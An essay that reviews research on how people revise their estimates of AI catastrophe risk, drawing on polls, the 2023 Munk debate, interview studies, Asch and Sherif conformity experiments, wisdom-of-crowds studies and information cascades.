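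In the largest AI Impacts poll, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument for danger, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was only 1.3 points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that a single short argument makes people more worried.

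An earlier poll had a very different result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Those who lowered it often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled the pollsters until they noticed that they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

The sample is small, and the pollsters changed the material between polls instead of randomly assigning people to one version or the other. But their explanation is plausible. If adding a list of objections can reverse the direction people move, whoever chooses the material has a lot of influence over the result. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but a moderator raised them and the book's author was there to answer.

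Both sides had equal standing at a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds.

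The audience's vote after the debate is less clear. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email. The video shows 61% for the motion and 39% against, but a reader of his post later copied a final count of 64% to 36% from the debate's web page. That count agrees with the official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), a swing of 3% and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the swing as 4%, possibly because of rounding.

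So 64% is the best figure for the closing vote, but I would not put much weight on a three-point change. Nobody has said how many people voted by email, and those who did may not have been typical of the audience. A technical error had also led the organisers to misreport the result of an earlier debate, on populism in 2018, when they announced that one speaker had won over part of the audience although there had been no net change.

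The audience votes at the Munk Debate show the net swing in opinion, but not how many people changed their minds. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) repeats a news report that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the swing would also have been 3 percentage points if 20% had switched from for to against and 17% had switched the other way. To find out how many people changed their minds, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

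The vote is also weak evidence of how likely the audience thought a catastrophe was. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 10% over the evening could reasonably have voted for the motion both times.

On the first test, the debate does better than the Harvard talk, since the average hardly moved and few people could have predicted which way it would go. Von Wendt, who was firmly on the worried side, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. But the average would also have stayed steady if nobody had listened, or if everyone had kept their opinion and just learned a few new reasons for it.

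The discussion under von Wendt's post shows how hard it is to apply the second test to a debate. Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark had clearly stronger arguments, and that LeCun and Mitchell relied on familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. If informed viewers disagree about which side argued better, a researcher can't easily use the vote to judge whether the audience followed the better arguments.

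The same commenter nevertheless moved somewhat closer to Bengio's view, because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the commenter already knew and accepted. People have no reason to change their views when they hear a good argument they have already taken into account.

### Do better arguments have more effect?

The AI Impacts polls included a check on whether people responded to the content of an argument. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. Participants rated it the third most compelling.

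The ratings may not mean much, even though this result looks like strong evidence against the idea that people can recognise a good argument. One reader pointed out that the music argument made quite a good case that AI will contribute to music, and some participants may have been rating that. All eleven arguments had average scores between 2 and 3 out of 5, so their scores differed little. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

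The changes in people's estimates are somewhat more encouraging. By this measure, the music argument ranked third from the bottom, and arguments about people misusing AI or losing control of ordinary human processes ranked near the top. But with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each argument, and perhaps 16 of them changed their estimate. With so few people, the ranking could easily be different if the study were repeated.

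The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. This surprised the pollsters, because people who worry about AI often cite experts in public. A reader suggested that it happened because the argument included the experts' estimate of the risk, about 5%, while participants' first answers had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. If the reader is right, the argument may have given people one of the better reasons in the study to change their minds, since someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate.

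A larger experiment suggests that what a text is about matters more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people in the United States answered questions before and after reading articles about AI. Most of them read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some, chosen at random, got versions that described these systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others got versions that avoided such terms. The wording had little or no effect on their opinions.

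The remaining 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, meaning the data were that many times as likely if opinions changed as if they did not. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not how much they changed.

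The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to catastrophe. The packet may have made people feel worse about AI without convincing many of them of the specific claim that Ruth's group would care about. A change could also have gone undetected, because the questions about losing control were different before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. The questions about safety testing also differed, so some of the apparent loss of faith in testing could come from the change in questions.

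This result partly passes the second test. People seem to have responded to a difference in content, as they should, and ignored a difference in wording that should not have mattered much. But Hou and colleagues did not compare a strong case for catastrophe with a weak one, so a badly argued Doomsday packet might have worked just as well. Everyone answered the second set of questions right after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the gloom lasted.

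### Several months later

Vael Gates is the only one of these researchers who followed up with people after a long delay. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Those who disagreed often said that testing or human oversight would catch the problem, or that engineers would solve it in the normal course of their work.

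Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. When Gates asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, 51% said yes, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These are the most hopeful figures in this literature, but also some of the hardest to interpret. Researchers could answer the question about beliefs only with yes or no, and they weren't asked which way their views had changed. Someone who had spent months working out why the arguments were wrong could truthfully answer yes. So we can't tell from the interviews whether views drifted predictably, or whether the researchers became more worried at all.

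There was no comparison group either. AI researchers read about AI all the time, so many of them might have changed their views between the winter and summer of 2022 without the interview, and some may have credited the interview with changes that had other causes. Gates also asked the follow-up questions, and it's easier to tell a friendly interviewer that the conversation mattered than that it didn't.

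The 15% who started something new at work are stronger evidence, because doing that takes more effort than ticking a box. Oddly, none of them had said during the interview that they were interested in working on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Perhaps their interest grew afterwards, or perhaps their new actions were small.

Gates also asked 58 of the researchers during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share among all the researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. People who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. This could be because real changes of mind tend to last, or because agreeable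 people say yes to both questions.

The transcripts show that some researchers' answers changed during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that AI with very general abilities would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might, with answers ranging from within 50 years to more than 200 years away. The analysts checked four of these nine cases and found that the estimate came after the "never". Some of these researchers may have changed their minds, but others may have meant "not for a very long time" and said so more precisely only when Gates pressed them.

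A better version of the study would be fairly cheap. A researcher could ask a few hundred people for their estimates, interview a random half of them, and have someone other than the interviewer ask everyone again six months later. With enough interviewers, some worried and some sceptical, the researcher could also measure how much the results depend on the interviewer.

It could also include the fourth test, whether people make better forecasts on related questions whose answers will become known. None of these studies tried this. At the Toronto debate, according to a comment on von Wendt's post, LeCun predicted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would soon be obsolete. Three years later, they were still prominent enough that Hou and colleagues built much of their experiment around them. If the organisers had asked the audience how likely LeCun's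 prediction was, both before and after he made his case, we could now check whether the debate had made their forecasts better or worse.

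## When people give way to a group, do they change their belief or only their answer?

In the talks, debates and interviews about AI risk, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the other people present. Psychologists have tried to separate the two since the 1930s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. They distinguish public compliance, in which a person says what the group says without believing it, from private acceptance, in which she comes to believe it.

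### Lines on a card

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the most famous experiment on giving way to a group. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line, and the other showed three lines, one of which was the same length as the single line. The students took turns saying which line matched. All but one of the students were Asch's helpers, who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds and answered correctly in the other six to avoid suspicion. The real subject sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

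The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group chose a wrong line, 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time. Asch (1956) reports in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that 29 of them never went wrong and six went wrong in all 12 rounds.

A single opponent had little effect, and subjects erred only 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger groups of up to 15 added little or nothing. When a partner gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. The error rate also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line even further off than the majority's. That dissenter gave subjects no evidence for the right answer, so he probably helped by making it easier to disagree.

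Asch also had the subject write his answers down while the others spoke theirs aloud. The error rate fell to 12.5%. This fits a prediction by Deutsch and Gerard, who expected people to feel less pressure to please a group when nobody could identify their answers. The drop suggests that about two thirds of the wrong answers were given for the listeners' benefit. But only 14 people took part in this version, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so they did not have full privacy.

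Asch's interviews show that people's answers did not always match their beliefs, whether they gave way or held out. Some of the students who gave way had quickly decided, "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Some who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw, so they would have seemed independent to an observer who counted only spoken answers.

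### A light in a dark room

Muzafer Sherif had earlier studied a question people couldn't answer by looking. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), he put people in a completely dark room, showed them a point of light for a few seconds at a time, and asked how far it had moved. The light never moved, but a still point of light seems to wander when nothing else is visible. Nineteen people did this alone, and each settled on their own typical distance, from about a third of an inch to nearly ten inches.

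Sherif then tested people in groups of two and three. Half the groups started with a session alone, followed by three together. The other half had three sessions together and then one alone. The results for the eight pairs show how far apart the two partners' median estimates were:

| Gap between partners, in inches | Pairs who began alone | Pairs who began together |
|---|---|---|
| First session, alone | 2.0 to 6.8 | – |
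| Last session together | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| Final session, alone | – | 0.2 to 0.7 |

People who first judged alone later moved their estimates a long way toward their partners'. People who began together agreed almost at once, and largely kept to the shared estimate when they later judged alone, with only the experimenter listening, so they seem to have privately accepted it. Only about a quarter of the people in the group experiments said the others had influenced them.

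Groups looking at the same motionless light settled on different distances, so people's estimates depended heavily on which group they were in. The second test of sound belief change is meant to detect this dependence, but the third, whether a change persists in private and after a delay, would not have detected it.

### Which of the two is AI catastrophe like?

Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is mostly like judging the light, because nobody can look at a card and see the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys showed that people also lack a natural scale for it. Someone who doesn't know whether 5% is a large or a small number can easily take her sense of scale from the people around her.

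The comparison isn't perfect. Sherif's subjects could share only their estimates of distance, whereas Ruth can ask a friend why he says 40%. Some questions about AI catastrophe are also more like Asch's lines, because a person can check the answer. Ruth can look up whether an AI system disobeyed an instruction in a particular test, and if she gives way on that, she may still privately know the right answer.

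Ruth also had an estimate before she joined her group. Sherif found that people who first judged alone converged less closely than those who began together, but he never tested the people who started alone by themselves again after the group sessions. His evidence of lasting influence comes only from people who first judged the light in a group. It applies best to someone who had never thought about AI catastrophe until friends brought it up, and that person has no earlier estimate to compare with the new one.

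### From lines to politics

Asch's result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people, 202 of whom provided usable data. Each sat with five helpers and judged ten sets of lines, and the helpers gave wrong answers on six. On those six, subjects who received only a fixed fee made errors 33% of the time. Subjects randomly chosen to also earn one Swiss franc for each correct answer made errors 25% of the time. So some of the original effect may have been politeness when no money was at stake, but most of it remained when subjects received a small payment for accuracy.

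The same people then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics aloud, after hearing the helpers agree on an answer. 72% of subjects said that trade unions should have more power when the helpers had said so, compared with 29% when the helpers had said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

The 38 points and the 33% for lines measure different things, though Franzen and Mader find them remarkably close. The 33% is measured against people who would almost always have been right alone. The 38 points are the difference between people whose group favored one answer and people whose group favored the other, so the effect of either group on its own was presumably smaller. Nobody asked the subjects for their private opinions, and some may have said yes to more power for the unions without caring much about it.

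### Forty minutes against a united group

Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, came closer to a real conversation and chose a subject their participants cared about. In November 2011, Penn State University fired Joe Paterno, its revered football coach, after police arrested one of his former assistants for sexually abusing children. In 2013 they asked Penn State students whether the university should have fired him.

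The students first filled in a private survey that covered this and four other campus issues. Thirty-four of them then each joined a separate discussion with two to four helpers who posed as students. Everyone read a page of findings from an investigation. The real participant then gave an opinion aloud first, and the helpers all took the opposite side. The helpers argued for 30 to 45 minutes, sometimes granting the participant a point. At the end everyone voted by secret ballot. A comparison group of 24 students read the same page and a summary of the helpers' arguments but did not take part in a discussion.

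Thirteen of the 34 (38%) voted against their original opinion on the secret ballot, compared with two of the 24 who only read (8%). Mallinson and Hatemi also had observers watch videos of the discussions and judge who had changed sides aloud:

| | Changed on the secret ballot | Did not change on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed aloud** | 33% | 10% |
| **Did not change aloud** | 10% | 47% |

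They think information combined with social pressure changed the answers of the 33%, pressure alone changed those of the 10% who changed only aloud, and information alone changed those of the 10% who changed only on the ballot. One student in this last group told the experimenter that he agreed with the others but refused to admit it in front of them.

The votes alone can't justify these labels. A student who felt no pressure and honestly reported being convinced by the arguments would be counted in the 33%. The comparison with the readers doesn't settle the matter, because a live opponent, unlike a written summary, can answer a person's particular objection. The discussion also gave people much more time to think. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore be due to better delivery of the arguments. But pressure was certainly present, as 47% of discussion participants volunteered that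 they had felt pressured or intimidated.

Only 58 people took part. The percentages in the table fit a total of 30 people better than 34, which would make each 10% three students. Sixteen of the people in discussions came from a pilot that did not assign people at random. Without them, the difference between talking and reading is about the same size, but chance would produce one that large about 10% of the time. The experiment makes it likely that a discussion changes more minds than a handout, and it shows that some people say one thing and vote another, but it can't show how common each kind of change is.

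For someone in Ruth's position, the most useful result may be that people secretly changed their minds about as often as they pretended to agree. Anyone who expects a group to produce only pretended agreement will miss the people who were persuaded but are too proud to say so.

### A week later

Levitan and Verhulst (2015), in *Conformity in Groups*, tested whether a group can sway people without giving arguments. In the second of two experiments, students gave their opinions privately on abortion, affirmative action, gay rights and immigration. Some then sat with a group of helpers who stated only positions such as "somewhat favor" in a neutral voice. Others, chosen at random, saw the same positions on a screen, attributed to earlier participants. All the students then answered the questions again.

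Students who had at first disagreed with the group on a question moved toward it 53% of the time with live helpers and 29% with the screen. Both versions gave the same information about what other students thought, so Levitan and Verhulst conclude that the extra movement came from a wish to fit in.

The researchers asked all the students again by email, usually about a week later. When students had moved toward the group, their opinion was still closer to the group's 52% of the time, compared with 21% when they had not moved. The effect was weaker among those who took longer to reply.

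The 52% probably overstates how much conformity lasts. Someone who answered the first survey carelessly and gave her real opinion from then on would be counted as having lastingly changed her mind if that opinion happened to be nearer the group's. Students were randomly assigned to live helpers or a screen, and comparing the two groups gives a fairer measure. With other factors held equal, those who sat with live helpers were about eight percentage points more likely to show a lasting change. The effect is modest, but the helpers said only a few words on each question, whereas Ruth meets her group every week.

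This weakens the third test, because a wish to fit in can produce a change that a person still reports when she is alone, days later. Levitan and Verhulst suggest that this happens because people who hear themselves express a view may infer that they hold it, or may feel uncomfortable about having said something they didn't believe and change their opinion to match. So if Ruth rounds her estimate up on group evenings to avoid an argument, she may come to believe the higher figure.

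### When giving way is sensible

Following a majority can still be reasonable. Other people often know things we don't, and as Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* points out, following them saves us from learning everything by trial and error. Even Asch's subjects had good reason to follow the majority, because if seven honest people with normal eyesight judge a line independently and agree, an eighth who disagrees is probably wrong.

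That defence fails if the others only copied the first speaker. Many of the subjects who gave way suspected that this had happened, so they are harder to defend than those who thought they had misread the card.

Experiments with payments suggest that people sometimes follow a group because they want to be right. Franzen and Mader describe one by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers on purpose. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small and other studies of payment have found different results, but the pattern makes sense, because people who can't see the answer and badly want to get it right will look to others. Whether that helps them depends on what the others know.

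One of Sherif's groups shows how following someone can help. Its three members kept reporting, correctly, that the light had not moved. One of them had held a finger in front of his eye and noticed that the light never crossed it. Sherif thought the group had converged on one person's judgment, apparently this man's. Before the next session he told them all to keep still, and their most common estimate rose to four inches. The others did well to agree with the man while he had a way of checking, but without it the group agreed just as closely on a wrong answer.

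### What carries over to AI

Conformity researchers have mostly studied subjects other than AI catastrophe, so we have to reason from those subjects. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers studies published from 2004 to 2022, on topics that include torture, food, moral dilemmas and punishments for sexual harassment. AI appears in the review as a possible source of pressure to conform. When forming English past tenses, people conformed to other humans but not to humanoid robots.

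The exact rates can't be applied to conversations about AI, because most of the subjects were students facing a unanimous group of strangers, while people who discuss AI usually know one another and disagree at least a little. Asch's results suggest that even one open dissenter would weaken the pressure considerably. Friends might exert more pressure than strangers because their approval matters more, or they might exert less because they forgive disagreement. Franzen and Mader leave that question open.

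People give way more easily when they are unsure, and that finding probably does carry over. In the experiment on past tenses, they conformed more when the task was ambiguous. Levitan and Verhulst found that students with the strongest opinions on an issue were about 26 percentage points less likely to conform than those with the weakest. I therefore expect estimates of AI catastrophe, which many people hold loosely, to be easier to shift than views on abortion. This applies equally to Paul among his sceptical colleagues and Ruth among her worried friends.

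Asking people why they changed their minds may not reveal which kind of influence affected them. In a 2021 study that Capuano and Chekroun list, 241 students voted on a jury case before and after a debate. Part of the change in their votes came with a change in how they rated the evidence. Ruth's ratings of the arguments for catastrophe could likewise shift along with her answer.

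## When does exchanging estimates make a group more accurate?

Ruth may get closer to the truth by moving toward her group, whatever her reasons for doing so. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophe, but researchers have had groups exchange estimates of facts that can be looked up, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Some groups became more accurate and others only came to agree. To make sense of this, we have to separate the accuracy of a group's average from the accuracy of its members.

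### Better members, same average

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 20, and they say 10, 30 and 50. Their average is 30, which is 10 too high, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The three individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 367. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 30, is about 267. The difference between 367 and 267 is 100, and this works for any set of estimates:

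crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

To prove it, write x for one person's estimate, m for the group's average and t for the true value. Then:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Averaged over everyone, the left side is the average individual squared error. On the right, the first term is the variance and the last is the crowd's squared error. The middle term averages to zero because people's distances above and below the group's average cancel out.

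Now suppose the three people talk, and afterwards say 28, 30 and 32.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10, 30, 50 | 28, 30, 32 |
| Average individual squared error | 367 | 103 |
| Variance | 267 | 3 |
| Crowd's squared error | 100 | 100 |

Two of the three people are now closer to the truth, and nobody is further from it. But their average is still 30, and their range no longer includes the true value. An outsider who hears only the later estimates will probably think 30 is well supported, and the three people may also take their agreement as confirmation.

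People can therefore become more accurate just by moving toward the average, even if nobody contributes a new fact. The average itself improves only if individual errors fall by more than the variance does. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) applies this rule to social influence in general. The identity also holds for probabilities, where the true value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

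### Seeing other people's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports something close to this pattern in a laboratory experiment. In sessions of 12, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, each five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and no one else's answers for the rest. They earned money for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

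When students saw other people's answers, their own answers varied much less, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Students nevertheless became more confident than they did when they answered without seeing other people's answers.

The identity also implies that if the variance falls and the crowd's error doesn't change, individual errors must have fallen. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this point and cites a reanalysis that confirmed it. So seeing one another's answers made the students individually more accurate, even though the group's average improved little or not at all. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the average.

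A few students gave enormous answers, which raised the ordinary average. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, while the geometric mean, which a few huge numbers affect much less, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale. Estimates of extinction risk have the same problem. If five people say 0.1% and a sixth says 60%, their ordinary average is about 10% and their geometric mean is about 0.3%, so it's not obvious what the group's estimate is.

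Becker's dissertation also describes a larger experiment, which he published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They asked 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

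In the decentralised networks, individual errors fell by 23% on average, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. Among people who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, individual errors fell by only 3%, and the group's average did not improve significantly. The networks improved because accurate people changed their answers less than inaccurate people did, so the group's answers moved toward those of the accurate people.

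In the centralised networks, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it.

Stubborn people may not be more accurate about AI catastrophe. Someone who is good at judging quantities has probably noticed this over the years, and can reasonably hold firm when guessing the number of candies in a jar. Nobody has had that kind of practice with catastrophes. The people in Ruth's group who never change their estimates may know the most, or they may just be the most invested in their opinion.

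### Talking it over in groups of five

These two experiments only let people exchange numbers, but *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) let them talk to each other. An audience of 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then split into groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

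Individual errors fell by 31% after the discussions. On the other four questions, which people answered a second time without discussion, the averaged answers improved by less than 3%. The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% lower than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

In the study by Navajas and colleagues, one group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first answers. The advantage of discussion appeared when they averaged the answers of several groups. After discussion, answers within a group were more alike, but the groups differed more from one another, so their errors could cancel out. An average of people who each came from a different group had 26% less error than an average of everyone from a few whole groups. Ruth hears only one group, so she misses this part of the benefit, however good the group's discussions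 are.

In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their agreement than averaging their numbers. People aren't always good judges of what influenced them, but a later experiment supports their account. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026) found that groups told to break a problem into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses.

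### Teams that forecast the news

Forecasting world events is more like judging the risk of AI catastrophe than estimating the height of a tower is. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes between 2011 and 2013, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone, some to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some to discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25.

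They scored forecasts by squared error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). These are the average first-year scores of people who had received no training in probability:

| | Middle two weeks of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.22 |

These individual scores could improve just because team members moved toward one another. But the people who saw others' forecasts could have done that too, and they gained much less. Team members could also share news articles and criticise one another's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. However, teams had received extra training in weighing evidence and giving constructive criticism, which may explain some of their advantage.

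Ten years later, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) challenged the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, and someone who picks easy questions and answers them late will look skilled. When the reanalysis controlled for these choices, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or reversed.

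Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of being a good forecaster. The original analysis also compared scores within each question, and teams kept their advantage after it adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers has proposed an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle the matter. All forecasters would answer the same questions in the same period. Teams seem likely to help somewhat with this kind of question, but the size of the benefit is uncertain until someone runs that test.

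### Why the results differ

Another experiment partly explains the conflicting results. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, randomly assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes, and the other half only saw one another's estimates over several rounds. The average estimate became more accurate in 54% of the groups that held a discussion and 45% of those that only exchanged estimates. Either figure could easily be due to chance.

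Discussion made 69% of groups more accurate when most of their first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but only 40% when most were on the other side. In groups that only exchanged numbers, the side most people started on made little difference.

Suppose four people say 15, 15, 15 and 75, for an average of 30. In a conversation, one person usually has more influence than the others, and the average moves toward that person's view. Three times out of four, that person will have said 15. So the group will probably improve if the true value is 20 and probably get worse if it is 40. This assumes that influential people are no more accurate than anyone else, and Becker and colleagues found almost no link between how much people wrote in the chat and how accurate they were.

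*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when a few extreme first answers had distorted the average, but equal influence worked better when the first answers were spread more evenly.

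Most estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are low, and a few are much higher. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average was 16.2% and the median 5%, so most researchers were below the average. If the evidence supports a figure below 16%, an open discussion among them would probably improve their average, and if it supports a higher one, a discussion would probably make it worse. We therefore can't predict whether discussion would help without knowing roughly what the right answer is.

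This prediction is uncertain because the chatroom groups were anonymous strangers with three minutes to talk. People who discuss AI for a year have time to learn who knows what, but also to form a hierarchy, which Becker and colleagues think could make influence more unequal than it was among strangers.

### When the same evidence counts several times

People who listen sensibly to one another can still all reach the wrong answer. Suppose the members of Ruth's group each judge privately whether a new argument about AI is sound, with a two-thirds chance of being right, and then give their answers in turn. The first two people say yes. Ruth, who speaks third, privately thinks the answer is no, but two judgments outweigh one, so she says yes. The fourth person realises that Ruth would have said yes whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her answer. Even if he privately thinks the answer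 is no, the first two judgments outweigh his, and he says yes too. Everyone after him does the same, even if the first two people were wrong.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process, called an information cascade, in 1992. Unlike some of Asch's subjects, nobody in a cascade is trying to fit in. The chance that the first two speakers are both right is 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people are in the same position. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it is. If 101 people voted privately instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

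A cascade can form because people hear conclusions without the evidence behind them. If Ruth explained why she doubted the argument, the fourth person would have something new to consider. But sharing evidence creates a different problem when people lose track of where it came from.

Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and a friend tells her about a worrying experiment. The result is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so her odds should rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Over the next month, three more friends mention the same experiment. If she triples her odds each time she hears about it, they reach 81 to 19, or 81%. That would be justified if her friends had described four separate experiments of this strength, but they all described the same one, so she should stay at 14%.

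Paul can make the same mistake at work. If he starts at a 30% chance of catastrophe and hears of a result that is three times as likely without a catastrophe as with one, he should fall to about 13%. If he counts that result four times, he falls to about 0.5%.

Both mistakes are easy to make because people seldom give their sources in conversation. One friend may describe the experiment, another may say that "the research looks bad", and a third may just sound more worried than last month. Ruth can guard against both mistakes by asking each friend how they know, then counting the separate experiments rather than the friends who mention them.

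Discussion can make this kind of error more or less common. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* analyses a model of people who pool evidence before they vote. Discussion usually helps them because they stop overcounting evidence that many of them already had, hear from people with more evidence, and can put together facts that mean little separately. The paper identifies four exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less accurate, in each case because people overcount widespread evidence even more.

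### Which parts of the argument can people demonstrate?

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when a person who is right can convince a group. On mathematical problems, one member with the correct answer could often convince the rest. On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, that member usually needed the support of at least one other. When a question had no answer that anyone could show to be correct, groups tended to follow the majority.

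Laughlin attributed the difference to how well people could demonstrate the answer. To demonstrate it, the group must share a way of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

Some parts of the argument about AI catastrophe meet these conditions. A friend can show Ruth that a machine can be dangerous without being malicious, and anyone can check the arithmetic for a six-step chain or look up what an AI system did in a safety test. Discussion should spread the right answers on these points, whether they make people more worried or less.

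Other parts of the question of AI catastrophe don't meet these conditions. Nobody can show a group how likely it is that future systems will try to undermine human control, whether people would notice in time, or whether the fate of other species is a good comparison. Groups that break a problem into parts may estimate the Eiffel Tower's height well because some of the parts are familiar, such as the height of one storey. If they break AI catastrophe into parts, they still have to guess most of the numbers.

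This can mislead a group that reasons well. Suppose Ruth's friends correct her mistake about malice, and then a mistake in her arithmetic. She will trust them more, and to some extent she should. But their being right about these points is little evidence that they can estimate the chance that safeguards will fail, and on that question she may in effect be following the majority.

### Keeping estimates independent

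The simplest precaution is for people to write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The group can then average these separate estimates, and later see who changed theirs and by how much. Sherif's experiment suggests that people who have already judged alone also converge less closely. The estimation experiments in Zurich, online and in the audience didn't test how much this precaution helps, because everyone gave a private estimate first. Groups that start talking straight away may do worse than these results suggest.

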